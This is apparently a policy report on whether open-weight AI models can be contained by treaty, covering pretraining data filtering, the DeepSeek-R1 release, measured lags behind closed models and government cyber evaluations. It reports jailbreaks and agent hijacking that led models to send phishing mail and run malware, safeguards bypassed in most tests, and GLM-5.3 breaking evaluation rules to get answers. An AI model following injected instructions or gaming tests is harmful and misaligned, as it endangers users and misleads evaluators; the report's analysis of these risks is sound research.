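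O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on biology questions that experts consider a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not drop. The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back, using up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

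These results come from small models and an attack that took only about 17 hours on two chips. Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information into the prompt, as a search engine might. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the information by searching gains little from the model. However, none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt.

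Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later re-tested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered version's advantage could disappear under a different attack. They still think filtering can be useful.

It is also unclear whether filtering works for models near the frontier. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies a filter that removes individual words and fragments instead of whole documents, and finds that its effect grows with model size. The paper calls for tests above 7 billion weights, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Kimi K3 is 400 times that size. Bengio and colleagues add that filters are expensive and make mistakes, and that they seem to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.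 A light filter may have no effect. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the text from several biology collections, and Wallace and colleagues could find no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology.

Developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. Evo 2 was trained on genomes, but not those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3 left many viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. The study measures the durability of filtering by how much computation it takes to recover the lost ability. This measure is useful for a treaty because governments could compare it with the computing power an unmonitored group might have.

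Only the developer can filter training data, and only before training. If filtering proves durable, an agreement could require it of the few states where companies train frontier models, and the states where people download those models would not have to do anything. The requirement would not affect models that have already been released.

### What the weights do not supply

Someone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. A senior engineer at Zhipu, also called Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest Chinese models changes little for this reason. The engineer said that most people cannot run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which could, has stronger models.

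The argument is strongest for harms that need many copies working at once. The user who ran Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s got about 17 tokens a second for a single request and 147 a second in total across 54 simultaneous requests. The higher rate comes to nearly 13 million tokens a day, which is enough for a small team but very little for an operation against thousands of targets. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips, according to Yotta Labs. The argument is weaker where one patient user could do great damage with a few long conversations, for example by getting advice on a biological weapon.

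Renting chips also weakens it. At Epoch AI's price of $2 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost less than $800 a day to rent, compared with about half a million dollars to buy. Vast.ai, a company that rents out chips, advertises in its article *Kimi K3* that a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can run the model, and that customers can rent one on demand. A group could therefore use Kimi K3 from a country that has no suitable machines, but the owner of the data centre housing the rented machines could ask who the customer was.

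A small model avoids this problem. Staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks used a laptop to run a distilled version of R1, which is a smaller model trained on R1's outputs (*Demystifying DeepSeek*). Distilled models are less capable than the originals, so they matter for misuse only if they are still capable enough. The gpt-oss model that OpenAI tested is between the distilled model and the full R1 in size. At half a byte per weight, it would take up about 60 GB, which fits on a single H100.

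The download also doesn't include the skill needed to use the model. The first program that the Kimi K3 user tried could not run the model on those chips, and the second worked only after two fixes to the settings. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from people who use a model unchanged to organisations with resources like a developer's. They point out that the first kind can depend on the others, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone. Each group still needs its own skill to carry out an attack, although a better model may supply some of that too.

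Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would have to get a laboratory, cell cultures and synthetic DNA from suppliers, because no model provides them. Tse and colleagues count compulsory checks on DNA orders among the defences that can make an open release safer. These checks work the same way whichever model the buyer has used, and whether or not anyone has removed its safeguards.

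## What did the release of DeepSeek-R1 show about how capability spreads?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned and funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had introduced a closed model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so the case provides evidence about both routes out of an agreement. It shows how a developer under export controls came close to the frontier, and how people elsewhere obtained the model without training one themselves.

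R1 came with the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that this was a change of policy. A month earlier, the licence for DeepSeek-V3 had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use.

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the model with the December 2024 version of o1. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.2 percent for o1, and the two scored nearly the same in competitive programming. R1 trailed on graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent against 75.7) and by a wide margin on obscure facts (30.1 against 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers,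 provided some outside confirmation. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model after the site adjusted for style.

By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from the pre-trained version of V3. It had this model write 16 answers to each problem in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn one point each, a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The training method then adjusts the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely.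 After 10,400 rounds, the model's success rate in the mathematics competition had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, without any fine-tuning on worked solutions.

This first model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the pre-trained model and trained it with both fine-tuning on readable examples and more reinforcement learning.

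The next table combines the costs in the R1 paper with those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Both assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Later stages of V3 | 124,000 | $248,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
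| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 figure of about $5.6 million covers only the final training run, though news reports often gave it as the price of building the model. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 figure omits experiments with a smaller model on older chips. Neither paper gives the company's total spending. The 2,048 chips in the V3 cluster would have cost about $64 million at the price MIRI gives for H100s.

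*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another open model, makes a similar point. It reports elapsed time instead of a single dollar figure, and describes repeated experiments to find the right settings for post-training. A competitor who copied DeepSeek's published settings could skip some of that work, so $5.9 million may be closer to the cost of repeating R1 than of developing it the first time.

The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training compute to predict about 2.5 million. This check cannot detect failed runs or show where the training data came from. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on outputs of OpenAI's models, which, if true, would make R1 a less independent achievement.

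### What the case shows about training

DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, which matters when thousands of them train one model. DeepSeek's engineers overcame much of this limitation by arranging the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. The controls made training near the frontier harder but did not prevent it.

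Other Chinese companies could do this too. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a Baidu model that used 2,016 H800s and a MiniMax model that used between 1,500 and 2,500. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models.

All of them are in China, though, and the treaty proposals that name particular states already include China. R1 therefore adds developers within the training states (T) but no new state. It is strong evidence against leaving China out of an agreement, but weak evidence about whether a company in a country with few chips and engineers could do the same.

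The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have banned the training run that produced V3, but the ban might have been hard to enforce. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a cluster of 2,048 chips draws around 2 megawatts, well below what the satellite method they describe could detect, so inspectors would have needed other evidence or China's cooperation.

The reasoning stage is a bigger problem for the draft. Epoch AI estimated its compute without knowing how many answers the model wrote in each round, and its estimate was well above the draft's cap on further training. DeepSeek has since published that number and the chip-hours. If the chips ran as fast as they did in pre-training, R1-Zero took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the later R1 stage about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The true figures are probably lower, since chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text.

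On these figures, the cap of 10²³ FLOP might not prevent a repeat, because the R1 stage falls well below it and R1-Zero only slightly exceeds it. The separate limit on unmonitored chips offers better protection. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for this work, which would have taken more than a year on the 16 chips that the draft exempts from monitoring.

### How the weights spread

Nobody abroad had to repeat any of this to use R1. Microsoft, an American company, began running R1 in its own data centres for its customers on 29 January 2025, nine days after the release (Microsoft, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, 2025).

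DeepSeek also published six distilled models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. It made them by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, which were already open, on 800,000 training examples. Stored at half a byte per weight, the smallest takes up less than 1 GB and the largest about 35 GB, so people who could not run the full R1 got a weaker form of its reasoning.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Few releases spread so fast. A month after its release, a later Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, NIST reports.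 Publication makes wide use possible, but most people will download a model only if it is useful and they have heard of it.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A cloud company can serve thousands of customers from one copy, while a hobbyist may download a model and never run it. Meinhardt and colleagues say that no central source has complete information, but they give some examples of use. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China had reportedly added adapted versions of DeepSeek's models to their systems. Huawei marketed the models through its cloud in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

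Others changed the model in ways DeepSeek had not intended. Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content, and R1 avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Users who ran their own copies reported removing this censorship. China could regulate DeepSeek, but it had no practical way to make people abroad keep the restrictions. A developer state would have the same problem if it wanted safeguards against weapons development to stay in place after a model was published.

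### Bans on the app

Several governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks. The US Navy told its members on 28 January not to use it, and two days later Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to block its chatbot there. In February, South Korea's regulator found that the app was sending user data to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and stopped new downloads until DeepSeek dealt with its concerns.

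These measures left the weights available. Microsoft had begun to offer R1 the day before Italy's order, and anyone in Italy could still download a copy. The regulators mainly wanted to protect personal data, so this does not mean the bans failed. A model running on a user's own machine does not have to send anything to China, and Meinhardt and colleagues say that running it locally or with a trusted host greatly reduces the risk. But the episode shows how little a state can do about a published model by acting against its developer. If Italy had considered R1 itself dangerous, it would have had to deal with every host and private copy within its borders, and could have done nothing about copies elsewhere.

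### What the US government found

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared R1, an updated R1 from May and the later V3.1 with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic on 19 tests. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model also matched V3.1's performance at 35 percent lower cost on average.

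The differences in security were larger. When CAISI's testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, by exposing them to malicious instructions. Agents based on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

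The NIST announcement is openly partisan and quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that American AI "dominates". The evaluation compares DeepSeek's models with American ones from mid-2025, so it does not contradict R1's strong showing against o1 in January. Its security results are still useful, and DeepSeek's own paper is consistent with them. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate and relied on an extra system to protect its own service. In that system, a program looks for risky words and a second model reviews the conversations it flags. DeepSeek recommended that other hosts build something similar, but it could not require them to.

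DeepSeek thus released R1 with safeguards that people could defeat without retraining the model. It is less clear how much harm this made possible, because the jailbreak test measured whether R1 responded to malicious requests, not whether its answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

### If R1 had stayed closed

If DeepSeek had offered R1 only through its app and its paid service for programmers, foreign companies could still have built products on the service, but China could have ordered DeepSeek to change or withdraw the model. An agreement would then have needed the cooperation of only one state, at least for this model.

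Fewer people would probably have used R1 if DeepSeek had not published its weights. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in a Scientific American article about Kimi K3 that publishing weights lets a company spread a model when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. DeepSeek also has limited computing power, and it had to restrict new registrations within a week of R1's release, after a cyberattack on its servers.

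If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed, how long the capability stayed contained would have depended on what else it withheld. The weights of V3 had been public since December 2024. If DeepSeek had still published the R1 paper, a company with a few hundred suitable chips could have tried to repeat the reasoning stage of training for about $300,000, plus the cost of any mistakes. Keeping R1 closed would have delayed such a company, but perhaps not for long.

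If DeepSeek had also kept V3 and its methods to itself, a competitor would have needed its own strong base model and a working training method. Alibaba already had some of this, since it had published a preview of a reasoning model in 2024. In April 2025 it released Qwen3, an open model that can reason step by step. Comparable open weights would therefore probably have appeared within months, though nobody can tell how much R1 sped up Alibaba's work. Restraint by DeepSeek alone would have delayed the spread for a while, but a longer delay would have required an agreement that also bound China's other developers.

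### The effect on other developers

R1 also changed what some of those developers chose to publish. Zhipu had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs its product strategy, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that R1 changed the leadership's mind. In the interview, which Cheung and Wang quote, Li said Zhipu realised that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from services: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Li also said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Zhipu had to publish its weights to enter the American market.

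This is one executive's account, given ten months later, but other companies made similar moves. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in nearly six years. Meinhardt and colleagues think R1 and the Chinese releases that followed probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open weights, though they note that some of the change in American policy was already under way.

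The influence had limits. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance still keeps its Doubao models closed, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max while publishing most of the Qwen family. Companies publish when they expect to gain from it. An agreement to restrict releases would have to overcome that incentive, which R1 strengthened by showing how much attention an open model could bring to a little-known company.

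### Open models since R1

Nobody has shown that R1 enabled a catastrophe. At release it could not use a search engine or other tools, and it is weak by current standards. Its release shows how quickly weights can cross borders, but not whether a company would publish a model it knew to be dangerous, or how governments would react if one did.

Later open models are far more capable. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. V4 Pro came close to the best American model in mathematics, but solved 32 percent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

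Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further that July. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers placed it well below the newest frontier models in hacking, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

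## How soon do open weights put frontier capability within everyone's reach?

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ widely, as they did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is partly because researchers use different tests and partly because they count the months of lag differently.

### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure an open model's lag is to find the first closed model that scored as well and count the days between their releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies this method to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 was on a par with that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

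By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag counted this way grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops, so averages over a period are longer than release-day figures. Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model at the start of December 2026, was 175 days behind when its weights were released. Without Chinese releases, the lag at that point would have been about six months instead of three.

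Epoch AI calculates the average lag of open models behind closed ones using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. For each day in a period, it takes the best open model published so far and measures the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with six months if the open model had needed the higher score outright.

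The estimated lag for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, depends a lot on the rule used to measure it. The model scored 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It could be called five months behind because it had not quite reached Gemini 3 Pro's score, or eight months behind because its score was closest to GPT-5's. Its margin of error runs from about 148 to 159, which also covers the scores of several later models.

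### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months. The rise to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one only five months. The gap in scores grew only from about 7 points to 8. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by roughly 8 points, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so four months looks low.

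Epoch AI gives another reason to think so. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, possibly because developers tune them to the public ones. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

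The lag measured on private benchmarks may be somewhat overstated. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the benchmarks, which could have raised closed models' scores. But the researchers speculated that the lag in real work is longer than the lag on private benchmarks, since developers of closed models have more paying customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores.

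Several people have tried to estimate when open models will catch up. The lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to it and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin gave this forecast little weight because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months over the same period. Raschka's figure for the lag on 3 December 2026, from a related index, was 93 days.

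*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring every model with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Once the best closed models get nearly full marks on an old test, open models can catch up on that test while remaining behind on harder problems.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. It also finds that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla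 campaigns for open-source software, and Dborin's line is a reason for caution about extending such trends.

The lag also varies by skill. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Hacking ability

The most detailed study of a dangerous skill is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed ones.

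The first part of the study uses 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. AISI classes 18 of them as suitable for a technical person without a security background, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

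The second part is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar closed model on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older |
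| Result on the simulated network | Level with Opus 4.5, just under seven months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
| Cost of a full attempt on the network | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI concludes that open models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 fits the 4-to-7-month estimate, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the network does not. It did worse there than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not at the frontier of hacking even when it came out.

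AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The testers could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-guarded company.

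Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code), and the testers asked again. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

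CAISI independently reached a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 in hacking and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, overall. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier in hacking and six months behind overall.

AISI warned that its figures did not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest advances in hacking it had ever seen. AISI and CAISI carried out a first test in July, when they examined Kimi K3 together a few days before its weights were due to be released. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model is told about a flaw and has to build a working attack on it, with credit for each stage it completes.

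| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. The two best closed models completed the attack six and seven times out of ten. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results. The testers describe the evaluation as preliminary, and they based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability only on ExploitBench. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company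 Irregular, has similar findings. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but Irregular could not verify a single success on its harder set of problems.

Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's general index. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the contrast between the model's general and hacking abilities. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's closed model Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would pick up general skills but learn little about building attacks. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot AI knows what went into the training data.

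In July, no lag in months could be calculated for the hardest ExploitBench results, because lag estimates cover only gaps that have closed and neither open model had matched those results yet. The wait for a match was short. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published its weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Researchers at Anthropic then tested the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview can. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. An ability that Anthropic had announced in April was therefore available for download four to five months later. Simple techniques got past the model's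 safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's results also suggest that GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes that the Firefox browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

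Epoch AI's overall estimate of the lag in hacking is longer than Anthropic's comparison implies. In October 2026, Barry calculated a version of the ECI for hacking and found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3's scores also need some care, because Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model broke the rules of some evaluations to get the right answers when Irregular tested it.

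### What the measured lag leaves out

All these estimates start from closed models that outsiders could test. Developers have their models for some time before outsiders can test them, and do not release all of them. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system that has no ECI score, so it cannot count towards the frontier. If a developer withholds a model for three months and an open model matches it four months after its release, the measured lag is four months but the true lag is seven.

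Unreleased models can also distort the trend. If closed developers held their models back for longer while open developers kept publishing at once, the measured lag would shrink even if neither group's abilities had changed. Outsiders cannot use the lag to prepare defences against abilities they have not heard of.

Few people can run a large model on the day its weights are released. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A group that can rent a server might get a frontier ability three to ten months after its public debut, depending on the skill and the test, while someone with a good home computer might wait up to a year.

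### Which route comes first

An outsider, such as a group in a state that has not joined an agreement, gains a capability as soon as someone publishes weights that have it, the outsider trains its own model that has it, or a closed model that has it is leaked or imitated, whichever happens first.

A small calculation shows how much each route contributes. The rates in it are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that a closed model already has some dangerous capability, and that each route has a constant chance of delivering it to the outsider, at the following average rates:

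- release: 2 per year, an average wait of six months
- the outsider's own training: 0.1 per year, an average wait of ten years
- leaks and imitation: 0.5 per year, an average wait of two years

If the routes are independent, their rates add up to 2.6 per year, and the expected wait is then 1/2.6 of a year, or about 4.6 months. The chance that each route comes first is its share of the total rate, so release comes first 77 percent of the time (2/2.6), leaks and imitation 19 percent, and the outsider's own training 4 percent.

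| Routes that remain | Combined rate per year | Expected wait | Chance of arrival within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.6 | 4.6 months | 93% |
| All except the outsider's own training | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 92% |
| All except leaks and imitation | 2.1 | 5.7 months | 88% |
| All except release | 0.6 | 20 months | 45% |

With these numbers, preventing the outsider from training delays the capability by less than a week, while preventing release delays it by more than 15 months. The calculation starts only once a closed model has the capability, so it is not an argument against limiting training in the developer states.

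The release rate has the best support, since an average wait of six months is within the range of measured lags. Assuming a constant chance of release over time is unrealistic, because open models seldom take only weeks, or as long as years, to catch up. But if release always came after exactly six months, the expected wait would be 5.2 months and release would still come first 74 percent of the time.

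The training rate is much less certain and depends on who the outsider is. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. A rate of 0.1 may suit most of them. For a state with many chips and experienced engineers, the rate might be closer to 1. Without release, that state would then wait 8 months instead of 20, so restrictions on release would achieve much less.

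### Why the routes are not independent

Open weights also help others train their own models, so closing one route can affect the others, which adding the rates ignores. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June. Competitors could therefore start from a model close to the one that Z.ai turned into a rival of Mythos Preview by August, although they lacked Z.ai's data and methods for the later training.

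A ban on release would remove this help, except what already-published models provide, so it would probably slow the other routes too. If both their rates halved, the wait without release would be 40 months. But a ban could also raise the rate of leaks and imitation, because people who cannot download a model have more reason to steal or copy one. If that rate doubled and the training rate stayed the same, the wait would be about 11 months. The 20-month estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

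If the accusation against Moonshot AI is true, open releases come quickly partly because they imitate closed models. In that case, developers of closed models would lengthen the lag by protecting their outputs better, even without any rule on publication.

Better training methods speed up every route except theft. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-5 came out less than six months earlier and scored only about two points higher on the ECI, but it took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure Epoch AI calls speculative. An outsider willing to wait half a year might therefore need only about a tenth of the computing power. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, running at the speed assumed earlier, could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in under six months. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of that size, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

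## Do misuse and loss of control escape by different routes?

The type of harm determines whether an outsider can wait for a capability to become cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies with frontier targets from those with fixed-capability targets. A frontier target concerns whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, so it moves. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid or make smallpox in a garage, that remains a concern after better models have appeared.

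Training the best model gets more expensive each year, while matching an older model gets cheaper. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If this continues for four years, a frontier training run would cost 16 times as much as today. If the computation needed for a given ability also keeps falling by the threefold a year that Scher and colleagues cite, and the price of computation stays the same, a run that matched today's best model would cost 1/81 as much as today. The frontier run would then cost about 1,300 times as much as the run that matched today's best model.

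### The argument for two routes

These trends suggest that misuse and loss of control would escape from an agreement in different ways. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker needs a certain level of help, and the model that gives it does not have to be the best in existence.
2. Any given level of ability becomes cheap, and open-weight models reach it within months or a few years.
3. Loss of control is most to be feared from the newest and strongest systems, because nobody has had to contain anything as capable before.
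4. Only a few organisations can train such systems.

Misuse escapes mainly by the release route if abilities spread and attackers can wait for them. Loss of control escapes mainly by the training route if the danger lies in the newest systems and few organisations can train them. An agreement against loss of control could then have few members and strict rules, while one against misuse would have to prevent publication or reach every place where people can run a model.

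Toner also treats loss of control separately from misuse, though she does not go this far. Her case against restricting access does not cover frontier targets or the risk of an AI takeover. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves.

### A strategy of keeping AI from terrorists

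Hendrycks and colleagues also deal with rival states and terrorists separately, and propose deterrence for rival states. A government that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Rivals would have reason to do so even if the government meant no harm, because a state that rushed and lost control of its AI would endanger everyone.

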